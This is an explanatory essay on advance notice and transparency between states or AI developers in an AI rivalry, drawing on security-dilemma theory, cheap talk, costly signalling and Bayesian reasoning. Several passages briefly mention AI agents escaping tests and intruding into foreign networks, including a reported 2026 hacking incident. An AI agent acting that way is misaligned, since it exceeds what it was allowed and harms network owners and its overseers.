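# Advance notice and transparency commitments in AI standoffs between states or developers

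## What is an AI standoff, and why can a move be misread as an attack?

An AI standoff is a confrontation between rival states or companies that are each building powerful artificial intelligence. They watch one another for signs of attack but cannot be sure how to interpret what they see. Suppose that analysts in one country are watching a large data centre in another. The operator stops admitting visitors and publishing its usual figures, and satellite pictures of the cooling plant suggest that the largest training run in the site's history has begun (a training run is the long computation that produces an AI model). The operator may be preparing a commercial product and guarding it from competitors, or it may be working for its government on a system that will break the other side's codes and find its submarines. The two look alike from outside for months, and the analysts must give their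 leaders an assessment before the model comes out.

The operator, or its government, could have told the other side in advance what was planned and what it would not do. Armed forces have long given each other such notice. How much it would help here depends on why an innocent act looks threatening.

### The parties and their moves

States control armies and spies, while developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic control AI models and much of the processing power, or compute, that trains and runs them. A rival government may not distinguish between the two. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, describes Chinese AI companies as tightly integrated with China's armed forces. The same passage urges closer partnerships between American AI companies and the US national security establishment.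 An analyst in Beijing who read it would have good reason to treat an American developer as an arm of the American state.

Official statements can prompt the same inference. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) recall that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing for AGI, and they point out that the US has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which would be odd in an all-out race.

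Several kinds of move are open to misreading:

| Move | What it may be | What a rival may take it for |
|---|---|---|
| A very large training run | Work on the next commercial model | A dash for a system that would put its owner permanently ahead |
| New secrecy around a project | Protection against theft | Cover for military work |
| Moving or hardening data centres | A precaution against sabotage | Preparation to survive retaliation |
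| An intrusion by an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself | A test that got out of hand | Espionage, or the start of a cyberattack |
| Sabotage of a rival's project | A single blow to slow one programme | The opening of a wider war |
| Withholding a discovery | Caution about a dangerous finding | Hoarding a weapon |

Unlike the other moves, sabotage is clearly hostile, but a rival can still misjudge how far it will go. Intrusions by AI agents are no longer hypothetical after the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face.

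Silence about discoveries is harder to interpret than it used to be. Generous and colleagues use code-breaking as an example. A small team of mathematicians might spend a year and perhaps a million dollars on one long-shot idea for factoring large numbers, a problem that some widely used codes rely on. AI agents can generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Because a rival can search so cheaply and would keep quiet about anything useful, Generous and colleagues conclude that a lack of public announcements shouldn't reassure anyone.

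*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes the dilemma that secrecy creates for an American project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. A rival state can keep pace if its spies get in, but if security keeps them out, the rival knows only that something large is under way and may intervene by force. Tight security also concentrates the project in fewer places, where a single attack could destroy it.

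### The security dilemma

None of this requires anyone to want a war. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a vicious circle in which those who fear attack gather power to protect themselves, which frightens others into doing the same. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it as a situation in which many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. One of its examples is the British navy. Britain depended on imports and wanted a fleet that could keep the shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid anyone's coast and cut off anyone's colonies, whatever its admirals intended.

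Jervis argues that a state's reaction to an ambiguous move depends mainly on how much harm a surprise would do. A country that can survive a surprise can wait for clear evidence, while a more fragile one has to act on the first ambiguous sign. He cites the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could live with a temporary Soviet lead and supporters thought such a lead meant near-certain catastrophe. There is a similar disagreement about AI. Some writers hold that the first state to reach superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that power. An official who believes this has no room to wait for clearer evidence, while one who expects espionage to wipe out any lead, as other analysts do, can let the dark data centre run.

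Leaders make the problem worse by assuming that rivals can see their good intentions. In 1950, as American troops in Korea approached the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger of Chinese intervention because he believed the Chinese understood that the Americans were no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders took it as proof of unremitting hostility, as Jervis (1988) recounts in *War and Misperception*. A government that thinks this way sees little need to announce its moves and treats a rival's objections as an admission of guilt.

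Even a warning can be mistaken for a threat. In 1973 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Nixon that the situation in the Middle East was unacceptable, and his foreign minister later said that war could break out there at any time. Both men may well have thought they were keeping a promise to consult about threats to peace. Jervis writes that the Americans took these statements as threats in the spring, and when war came in the autumn, they complained that Moscow had given no warning.

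### Reassure or threaten?

How a worried government should respond depends on whether it thinks its rival is frightened or predatory. Jervis describes two models of how wars start, which call for opposite responses. In the spiral model, based on the First World War, each side exaggerates the other's hostility and relies on threats that confirm the other's fears. The remedy is to convince the rival that one does not intend to attack or exploit it. In the deterrence model, based on the Second World War, an aggressor underestimates its opponents' willingness to fight and reads their concessions as weakness. The remedy is to stand firm. Announcing that a training run is commercial and will stop at a stated size is a form of reassurance. It helps with a frightened rival, but a predatory rival learns from it how little it has to fear and for how long.

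Jervis thinks the two camps disagree mostly about the rival's intentions, which no theory can settle. Lecture notes on his work, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), list circumstances that make concessions risky: the other state is an aggressor and knows it, its claims are illegitimate, it is strong, or what it demands would increase its power to take more. The last of these applies to AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes feedback loops in which an early lead in AI helps a developer build better systems faster, so conceding a few months now may do more damage than conceding a few months later.

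Jervis thinks that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because threatening acts are dramatic and people hardly notice cooperative ones. This somewhat favours reassurance. But rising tension does not prove that anyone has misunderstood. Japan and the United States took increasingly harsh measures against each other before 1941 because Japan would not give up dominance of China and the United States would not accept it. Better communication would have revealed the conflict sooner. Jervis advised looking for policies that mix firmness with credible promises and do not fail disastrously if the guess about the rival is wrong. He admitted that neither statesmen nor academics had quite worked out how to do this.

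Separate notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the term "spiral model" only for conflicts that misperception feeds, and distinguish these from tragic conflicts, which arise from competition for security. The distinction matters for advance notice because information can correct a misperception, but it helps much less when two governments see each other accurately and each is less safe because of what the other is building.

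### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argued that the dilemma is sharper in some periods than in others, largely because of two variables. The first is whether offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He divides this into two questions: whether a dollar of defence offsets a dollar of attack, which shapes arms races, and whether striking first brings an advantage, which shapes crises. The second variable is whether the preparations that protect a country also equip it to attack. When they do not, a state can protect itself without threatening its neighbours, and states get warning when another state starts buying weapons suited to attack.

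States are in the most danger when offence has the advantage and preparations for attack and defence look alike, a combination Jervis calls "doubly dangerous". Europe before 1914 came close to this. If defence has the advantage but the preparations still look alike, which he thought was the usual case in history, cautious states can generally coexist. If offence has the advantage but the preparations look different, a state may still attack, though others will have warning. States are safest when defence has the advantage and looks different from offence. Beliefs about which has the advantage matter as much as the facts. By 1914, trenches and machine guns had already given defence the advantage, but the general staffs believed offence had it and rushed to move first.

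Nobody has established whether AI favours attack or defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that work on AI for defence may also speed up offensive capabilities and shift the balance unpredictably; tools that find software flaws, for example, help both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Some strategists fear that AI could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent by locating missile submarines and mobile launchers, or by enabling missile defences to stop every incoming missile. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such schemes, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues, who report both views, add that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make leaders quick to launch. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues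 that asking whom the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the term has so many meanings, and that it is better to ask how AI shifts the balance.

It is hard to tell whether an AI system is meant for attack or defence. Jervis's clearest example of a purely defensive system is a fortress, because it cannot move. A trained model is nearly the opposite, since its owner can copy it to another computer and use it for another purpose. Planes and missiles can be counted, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that current tests of its abilities are imprecise. Jervis also observed that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, so a project that goes quiet for ordinary commercial reasons can look offensive.

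Even hardening a data centre could seem threatening, because it could protect a project from attack while it works towards something its rivals fear. Jervis classed the hardening of missile silos as purely defensive, because it does not make a first strike easier. But he also recalled that in 1936 Germany's foreign minister expected new fortifications in the west to change the calculations of central European states, once they saw that France could no longer march into Germany.

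Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, disputes this reasoning. He argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete, whether technology favors offense or defense. If he is right, making AI projects easier to interpret would reduce tension less than Jervis's scheme implies.

### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

A pre-emptive attack is a strike by a government that believes the other side is about to strike. Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as an example. A preventive attack is a strike by a government that sees no immediate threat but believes its rival is growing stronger, so that fighting now looks better than fighting later. Both motives can be present at once. Jervis thought that in 1914 Germany's belief that its position would worsen with time might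 have led to a preventive war even without the pressure to move first.

Advance notice mainly helps to avert pre-emptive attacks. If a government fears that a burst of activity at a data centre is preparation for a cyberattack next week, a believable message that the activity is something else removes the reason to strike. A preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming more powerful, doesn't depend on that misreading. Telling a government considering one when the most powerful training run in history will start may lead it to attack before then.

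Nobody can say with much confidence how likely a preventive attack over AI is. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider whether AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that states would attack: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, strikes might not eliminate a programme, and the leading contenders, China and the United States, both have nuclear weapons. They think the danger would rise sharply if a rival's systems were clearly improving themselves quickly. Even then, it would be unclear whether and when to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critique of threats to sabotage AI projects, argues that there is no obvious threshold for attacking and that intelligence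 about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war.

AI may also blur the line between preventive and pre-emptive motives for attack. A shipyard takes years to shift the balance of power, which leaves time for talks. If leaders come to believe that one training run could produce a decisive advantage within weeks, they will treat its start much as earlier leaders treated mobilisation, and those with a preventive motive will act as hastily as if they were pre-empting an attack.

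### Notice, disclosure, verification and limits

People who propose "transparency" in AI may mean any of four things, which the dark data centre can illustrate. One is notice, which means telling a rival about an action before it happens, or about an incident as soon as it is known. The operator's government might tell its rival three days ahead that the site will close to visitors and a large commercial run will begin. Notice also includes warning that an agent has escaped a test and entered foreign networks, the kind of message that an incident channel between Washington and Beijing would carry.

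Disclosure gives information about capabilities, facilities or plans, whether or not action is about to follow. The operator might publish how many chips the site holds and how its latest model scored on tests of hacking skill. Diplomats class notice and disclosure as confidence-building measures, which are meant to reduce the fear of attack without limiting weapons.

Verification means checking a statement without having to trust whoever made it. For instance, chips at the site could keep a tamper-proof record of their computing, which the rival's inspectors could compare with the announced size of the run. According to Jervis, inspection relieves immediate worries and warns of coming dangers, but even a perfect system cannot guarantee that the other side will not turn aggressive later.

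A binding limit restricts the action itself. For example, two governments might agree that no training run will exceed a fixed number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure compute. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a more ambitious limit, a guarantee that one state's AI work will not undermine another's nuclear deterrent. Without verification, such a limit is only a promise, and Jervis pointed out that leaders who make promises in good faith cannot bind their successors.

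## Why would a rival believe an announcement?

A government that announces a training run wants its rival to relax, and the rival knows this. In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Little describes the central puzzle of persuasion as why anyone would listen to a speaker who is plainly trying to change their mind. Two answers matter for notice between rivals. The two sides may want enough of the same things that honesty benefits the announcer. Or the announcement may be a costly signal, which is informative because a party with other intentions would lose too much by copying it.

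### When talk is enough

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff and binds nobody. Such a statement can still inform, as an example in Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) shows. A company doesn't know how able its new employee, Sally, is, and must give her either a demanding job or an easy one. If she would find the easy job dull when able and the demanding one miserable when less able, she tells the truth and the company believes her. If the demanding job pays more and nobody can monitor her work, she says she is able whether or not it is true, and the company learns nothing. Sally's message in the first case is self-signalling, Farrell and Rabin's term for a message that the speaker wants the listener to believe if, and only if, it is true.

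Rivals usually fall somewhere between these cases. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who acts on the sender's report, when their interests differ. It proves that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth. An exact figure is not credible because the sender would distort it, and would distort it further if the receiver corrected for the distortion. A broad category can be honest because the sender could lie only by naming a different category, which would mislead the receiver by more than the sender wants.

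Suppose a training run is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 1, and its operator wants the rival to think it is 0.1 smaller than it is. (If the operator looked much weaker than that, the rival would stop taking it seriously.) The operator can honestly call runs below 0.7 "modest" and runs above 0.7 "large". The rival then estimates 0.35 for a modest run and 0.85 for a large one, the midpoints of the two ranges. An operator with a run of 0.9 wants an estimate of 0.8, so it prefers "large", which gives 0.85, to "modest", which gives 0.35. With three categories, some operators would gain by choosing a false label, so the rival couldn't rely on the labels. If the operator wants to understate by 0.25 or more, even two categories are unreliable and the rival should ignore the announcement. A rough description can therefore be more believable than a precise one.

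Ignoring cheap talk altogether can also be rational. If the listener ignores the speaker, the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful, and if the speaker's words are meaningless, the listener is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd among people who share a language, since such people start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Sally's employer can answer that question easily, but an analyst looking at the dark data centre can think of both an innocent reason and one that is not innocent.

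### Aumann's objection

Notice is mostly about what a party is going to do, and Farrell and Rabin add another test for messages of this kind. A message is self-committing if the speaker would have reason to carry it out once the listener believed it. In one example, two hunters each choose between hunting stag and hunting rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9, and if both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, she gets nothing, while the other has all the rabbits to herself and gets 8. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing because, if the partner believes it and hunts stag too, the speaker gets 9 by keeping her promise and only 8 by hunting rabbits.

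The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that a promise to hunt stag is not self-signalling, because a hunter would make it whatever she intended. Even if she secretly plans to catch rabbits, she wants her partner to chase the stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. Her partner should therefore learn nothing from the promise. The partner also has good reason to be wary, since with these payoffs hunting stag is worthwhile only for someone at least seven-eighths sure that the other hunter will do the same. Advance notice of a peaceful training run has the same weakness, because peaceful and aggressive governments would both like their rivals to stand down.

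Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force but suspect that talk would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal. Their evidence is indirect and comes from price fixing. An invitation to fix prices also fails Aumann's test, since each firm wants its competitor to restrict output whether or not it plans to do the same, yet antitrust law treats such conversations as dangerous. In theory, at least, Aumann's position is stronger, unless the speakers differ in some way that leads them to choose different words. Charness (2000) tested the dispute experimentally in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*.

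### Can talk stop an arms race?

Baliga and Sjöström (2004) found such a difference in *Arms Races and Negotiations*. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's. Almost every government would prefer that neither build, but would build if it expected the other to. A very few have costs so low that they build whatever they expect the other to do.

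A few governments that would build regardless of what the other side does can be enough to cause an arms race. A government builds if its cost is below (1 − p) × µ + p × d, where p is the chance that the other side builds, µ is the gain from being the only one armed and d is the loss from being the only one unarmed. Suppose costs are evenly spread between 0 and 1, µ is 0.05 and d is 1.5. Then 5% of governments build whatever happens. Allowing for that 5% raises the cut-off to about 0.12, so 12% build. Allowing for that 12% raises the share to 23%, then 38%, 60%, 92% and finally 100%, so an arms race is certain even though 95% of governments would rather avoid one.

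Now let each government first say, at no cost, that it is a hawk or a dove. One would expect them all to say "dove". Baliga and Sjöström show that there is an equilibrium in which they don't:

- Ordinary governments, which are by far the most numerous, say "dove" and mean it.
- Very tough governments also say "dove", because that is the best way to keep the other side unarmed while they build.
- Fairly tough governments, which would build unless confident that the other side will not, say "hawk".

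If both governments say "hawk", neither builds, because each has learned that the other is willing to hold back if its rival does too. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", ordinary governments hold back and very tough ones arm. Fairly tough governments say "hawk", accepting a higher risk of facing an armed rival, because they care most about knowing what the rival will do. This also stops fear from spreading among the governments that say "dove", because the fairly tough would have been the next to arm out of fear. When governments that would build whatever their rival did are rare enough, talk cuts the chance of an arms race from 100% to almost zero.

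In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the most dangerous senders also make peaceful announcements. Their example of such an "insincere dove" is Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British and did not intend to respect the treaties he signed. Their example of a hawk is Ronald Reagan, who denounced the Soviet Union and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. In the model, a dovish message calms a frightened rival who already believes that aggressors are rare, but it doesn't reveal whether the sender is one, so it does little to reassure a rival who no longer believes they are rare.

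Baliga and Sjöström identify two more limits on what talk can achieve. If striking first brings a large advantage, each side wants to attack even a peaceful opponent, and talk is useless. Talk also can't fix a warning system that gives false alarms, because the problem is the instruments rather than doubts about the other side's aims. Both limits are relevant to AI rivals, who may fear that the other will gain a decisive lead and may be unable to see each other's progress clearly.

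Real governments can also do more than choose whether to arm. In Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), a state that feels threatened can realign its alliances, strike first or drain the other side's resources, and an adversary's words alone can change what the state believes about the adversary's intentions. A hostile remark is easy to make, but it may provoke a reaction that seriously harms the state that made it.

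### Four ways to pay for credibility

An honest hunter gains 2 if her partner believes her (9 instead of 7), while one who plans to catch rabbits gains only 1. If sending the message lowered the sender's payoff by 1.5, only the honest hunter would gain by sending it.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by doing something expensive upfront, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether it depends on what the sender does afterwards. These two distinctions give four combinations, and he named the other two installment costs and reducible costs.

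| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example with a threat or alliance | Possible counterpart for an AI announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory | Building a site where a rival's experts can attend briefings |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base for years | Staffing a permanent liaison office |
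| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public threat that voters would punish a leader for abandoning | A public pledge not to exceed a stated size of training run |
| Reducible | Now, with some of the money coming back if it keeps its word | Civilian shelters, which make a threatened war less costly | A deposit that a third party returns if the state keeps its pledge |

Quek was writing mainly about threats. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies his scheme to promises about AI, and the change matters most for reducible costs. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated military families from the American base at Guantánamo. Soviet military intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, which was among the last things Nikita Khrushchev learned before he proposed a settlement. Quek argues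 that such preparations reduce what a government would lose by fighting and so make its threat to fight more believable. They would make a promise of peace less believable. A government that announced a harmless training run while moving its engineers into bunkers would be spending money on something that undermined its announcement.

Patell and Guest propose escrow, in which a state hands valuable assets to a third party, recovers them if it shows restraint, and forfeits them if it breaks its commitment. They are less hopeful about sunk and installment costs, which don't make attacking less attractive because the state pays them whether or not it later attacks. An aggressor may be willing to pay them to look peaceful. Escrow might also fail to restrain a state about to gain overwhelming power, because that power could be worth more to it than any deposit.

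Even a costly threat can be a bluff. Fearon found that leaders never bluff in equilibrium when they use only one of his two methods. But Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, showed that bluffing becomes possible with mobilisation, which combines the two. A government pays for mobilisation whether or not it fights, and mobilisation also improves its odds of winning a war. Most real acts combine the two methods as well.

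Reassuring a rival is probably harder than threatening one. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, stresses that a credible signal has to be one that would harm a dishonest sender, though it need not harm an honest one. Resolved states can make many threats that do them no harm but would badly hurt a bluffer. Peaceful states mostly have to lower their guard, which is risky for them too. A rising power has particular trouble reassuring others, because it may behave well only while it is weak. The receiver also may not know why a state is being friendly. A state that scrupulously reports its commercial training runs may be peaceful, or it may care little about those runs and a great deal about the military ones it leaves out.

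### Audience costs

Leaders most often tie their hands by speaking in public. Audience costs are the penalties a leader suffers, mostly at home, for failing to carry out a public threat or promise. If a president tells the nation that a training run will stop at a certain size and it doesn't, opponents can accuse the president of lying. A confidential message to the rival's embassy creates no such risk. Patell and Guest treat such private assurances as a standard example of cheap talk.

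In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but they also run a greater risk of war, because a leader who has made a public threat finds it hard to retreat. Announcements about AI may carry a milder version of the same danger. A government can quietly shelve a secret project when a rival objects, but it would appear to be giving in if it shelved one it had announced on television.

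How much audiences care is uncertain. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. But Quek also cites recent work suggesting that these costs matter in authoritarian states as well as democracies. Promises of restraint look weaker still. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to gain by it. Foreign governments might punish that country in later dealings, if it still needed them.

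Companies and investors may be a better audience than voters. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* argues that leaders with good intentions can reveal them simply by saying that they mean to cooperate, if firms under intense competition make sufficiently costly adjustments in expectation of that cooperation. An AI developer that announced a pause would start a similar process if its customers signed contracts with other developers and its suppliers sold their chips to other buyers.

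### Dear enough, but not too dear

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built the best-known model of how mistrustful states can reassure each other. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, restate it in simple numbers. Two states meet twice, and at each meeting both decide at the same moment whether to cooperate. If neither does, both get 0. A state that cooperates alone loses 1. The remaining payoffs depend on a state's type, the hidden characteristic that its rival is trying to infer:

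| Outcome for the state | Trustworthy type | Hostile type |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the first meeting between two states has half as much at stake as the second, and each state puts the chance that the other is trustworthy at 0.2. Suppose also that trustworthy states cooperate at the first meeting and hostile ones don't, so each side learns which kind the other is. Would either kind of state want to act differently?

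A trustworthy state that cooperates has a 0.2 chance of meeting another trustworthy state, which gains it 1 now and 2 later, and a 0.8 chance of losing 0.5. On average it gets 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If it refused, it would get 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and lose the later cooperation, so it cooperates. A hostile state that exploits the other side immediately gets 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 on average. If it pretended to be trustworthy in order to cheat at the second meeting, it would get only 0.2 × (0.5 + 2) − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1. Since a hostile state does better by exploiting immediately, cooperation at the first meeting identifies a trustworthy state.

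This fails if the stakes of the first meeting are too low or too high. If the first meeting is worth 0.3 times as much as the second, the hostile state gains by pretending to be trustworthy (it expects 0.22 if it pretends and 0.12 if it doesn't). If the first meeting is worth 0.9 times as much, even the trustworthy state refuses to cooperate (it expects 0.04 if it cooperates and 0.18 if it refuses). With these payoffs, and with initial trust t below one-half, the stakes have to lie between 2t and 2t / (1 − 2t), or between 0.4 and 0.67 for t = 0.2. The range exists because both types lose equally when someone exploits them, but the hostile type also gives up a chance to exploit the other side when it cooperates.

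Kydd concluded that peaceful states can always find a suitable signal, however deep their mistrust. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst of one another, object that real signals are nearly always too weak to convince or too dangerous to send. Yoder and Haynes accept Kydd's logic, though their own laboratory subjects cooperated less than his model predicts. They note that a rival model by Acharya and Ramsay, which seems to favour the offensive realists, allows only cheap talk and so doesn't refute his argument. The arithmetic partly supports the offensive realists, however. At t = 0.1 the workable range has shrunk to between 0.2 and 0.25, so states that trust each other least must also judge the stakes most exactly.

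This suggests starting AI notices with matters of moderate importance. An aggressor loses nothing by telling a rival about a new chatbot, while even a peaceful state would be reckless to reveal everything about a secret military programme. A report that an AI agent has escaped from a test, with enough detail for the rival to find the agent, might be about right.

### How much should one notice change a belief?

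Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an exact answer. Suppose that a government thinks there is a 0.3 chance that its rival is aggressive. From experience it believes that peaceful states give notice of large training runs 90% of the time and aggressive ones 30% of the time. Out of 100 rivals, 70 are peaceful and 63 of those give notice. The other 30 are aggressive, and 9 of those give notice. So 72 notices arrive, 9 of them from aggressors:

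9 / 72 = 0.125

The remaining 28 rivals say nothing. Of these, 21 are aggressive and 7 are peaceful:

21 / 28 = 0.75

Notice cuts the estimated chance of aggression by more than half. But if aggressors also give notice 90% of the time, 27 of the 90 notices and 3 of the 10 silences come from aggressors. Both fractions are 0.3, the same as the government's initial estimate. A rival can learn from an announcement only if the two types give notice at different rates, so it learns nothing from even a sincere announcement if an aggressor would have made the same one.

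In this example, silence changes the rival's beliefs more than notice does. Notice divides the odds of aggression by three, and silence multiplies them by seven, because peaceful states so rarely stay silent. This effect becomes extreme when senders can prove what they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of this kind, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. If every operator can prove the size of its training run, those with the smallest runs do so to look harmless. The silent ones now look worse on average, so those with the next smallest runs disclose too, and this continues until the rival treats silence as an admission of a very large run.

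When silence is treated as evidence of aggression, a peaceful state that fails to give notice risks being attacked. Suppose the government will attack if it puts the chance of aggression above 40%, which would be reasonable if it thought a needless war two-thirds as bad as failing to stop a real aggressor. Before anyone gave notice, it put the chance at 30% and left everyone alone. Now that notice is customary, a peaceful state whose officials forget to send the message, or whose lawyers take a week to approve it, looks 75% likely to be an aggressor, which is above the government's threshold. Seven of the 100 rivals are in this position.

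Whether the custom of giving notice is worth having depends on how frightened the government was to begin with. If its initial estimate were 0.5, it would have attacked everyone. Receiving notice would lower the estimate to 0.25 and spare the 90% of peaceful states that gave notice. But in a calm relationship, the custom mostly makes silent rivals look guilty, unless the government checks with them before acting.

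A rival also needs some basis for the figures of 90% and 30%. Armies that have exchanged notices for decades can consult the record, but a government receiving its first notice about an AI project has almost nothing except its guess about why an aggressor would or wouldn't have sent it.

### Why an aggressor might keep quiet

An aggressor's best reason not to copy a peaceful state's notice is that it would lose the advantage of surprise. A useful notice names a place and a time, so the rival knows where to point its satellites, when to put network defenders on duty and what would count as a departure from the plan. Because a peaceful state has no surprise to lose, notice is the sort of signal that Yoder describes as harmful mainly to dishonest senders. In Quek's terms, it resembles tied hands, because the sender is worse off only if it attacks.

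Notice separates the two types when both of these hold:

- The aggressor's gain from winning the rival's trust is smaller than the value of surprise.
- The peaceful state's gain from winning that trust is larger than its cost of giving notice.

The percentages in the example can arise as follows. Suppose the value aggressors place on surprise is evenly spread from 0 to 10, and trust is worth 3 to each of them. The 30% who value surprise at less than 3 will give notice. Peaceful states value trust at 4.5, and their losses from giving notice are evenly spread from 0 to 5, so 90% of them give it. If trust became worth 9 to aggressors, 90% of them would also give notice, and the rival would learn nothing from it. The rival would then have reason to stop trusting notices, and aggressors would gain much less by giving them, so the share of aggressors giving notice would probably settle somewhere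 in between.

The condition fails in several ways. An aggressor can give a vague notice ("major computing activity this year"), or one that arrives too late for the rival to act on, without losing the advantage of surprise. A false notice may even help it surprise the rival, if the rival accepts the announced exercise or test as the explanation for preparations that would otherwise have alarmed it. The condition may also fail for a state about to gain overwhelming power, because an aggressor that expects to win by steady growth has little use for surprise and mainly needs to be left alone.

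Peaceful states may also have good reasons to keep quiet. Thieves could learn from an announcement what to steal, and a government considering a preventive attack could learn how long it has left to act. If so, silence proves little, and a rival that treats it as proof of hostile intent will sometimes attack a peaceful country.

### When the message goes astray

The example so far assumes that every notice arrives. Suppose instead that one in five is lost, perhaps because a message goes unread or nobody answers the telephone at night. The notices that get through are as informative as before, because the rival now receives them from 72% of peaceful states and 24% of aggressors. The ratio is still three to one, and the estimate still falls to 0.125. Silence becomes weaker evidence, so the estimate after it drops from 0.75 to about 0.54. That is still above the attack threshold of 0.4, and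 28% of peaceful states now appear silent, up from 10%, so nearly three times as many are at risk of attack. About half of all notices would have to be lost before a rival who accounted for the losses stopped attacking on silence alone.

A rival that mistakenly thinks the line is perfect is even more dangerous, because it will keep treating every silence as 0.75.

Garbled messages weaken both notice and silence as evidence. If the rival mistakes notice for silence, or silence for notice, 10% of the time, its estimate should be about 0.15 after an apparent notice and 0.61 after an apparent silence.

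What happens after a notice is misread depends on whether both sides know about the error. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, find that public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict traps, and that limited memory produces cycles of conflict. When a misreading is private, a state that sent an honest notice sees its rival arming for no apparent reason and arms in reply, and each then takes the other's response as evidence of hostility. Requiring the receiver to read each notice back to the sender would help, because a missing reply would reveal a lost message and the sender could call before the rival draws its own conclusions.

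## Does stating an action's limits in advance stop it from looking like aggression?

A timely and clear notice can still describe an attack. Since 2017, governments have several times warned of missile strikes shortly before launching them, or announced what they were not targeting. The other side usually complained of aggression anyway, but whether it fired back varied more from case to case.

### Limits that both sides can recognise

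The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard account of how wars stay limited in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published 1960). He argued that enemies can keep to a limit they have never negotiated if each expects the other to recognise the same one. To find out which limits people recognise, he asked subjects to play opposing commanders. Each had to choose a line on a map for his troops to occupy, without talking to the other, and the armies would clash unless the two lines matched. Of the 43 subjects, 28 drew their line along the river, while the other 15 drew 14 different lines.

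Schelling concluded that a workable limit must differ from the alternatives in kind rather than degree. "No gas" held in the Second World War because it was simple, whereas "some gas" would have left open how much, where and against whom. In Korea, the coast and the Yalu river helped confine the fighting. Everyone could also tell an atomic weapon from any other kind, but a limit on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to recognise. Similarly, a government can show where it will stop by sending an ally equipment but no soldiers, but not by sending only a few soldiers.

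One side can sometimes set a limit by itself. In another of his examples, a plane passenger remarks idly to his neighbour that if he ever had to meet somebody down there, he would head for the highest hill. The plane then fails and the two parachute out separately. The neighbour will make for the hill, even if he thought it a stupid idea, because it is the only suggestion they have both heard. This is a good argument for stating limits in advance, because a stated limit can become the obvious place to stop even if the enemy doesn't accept it or reply.

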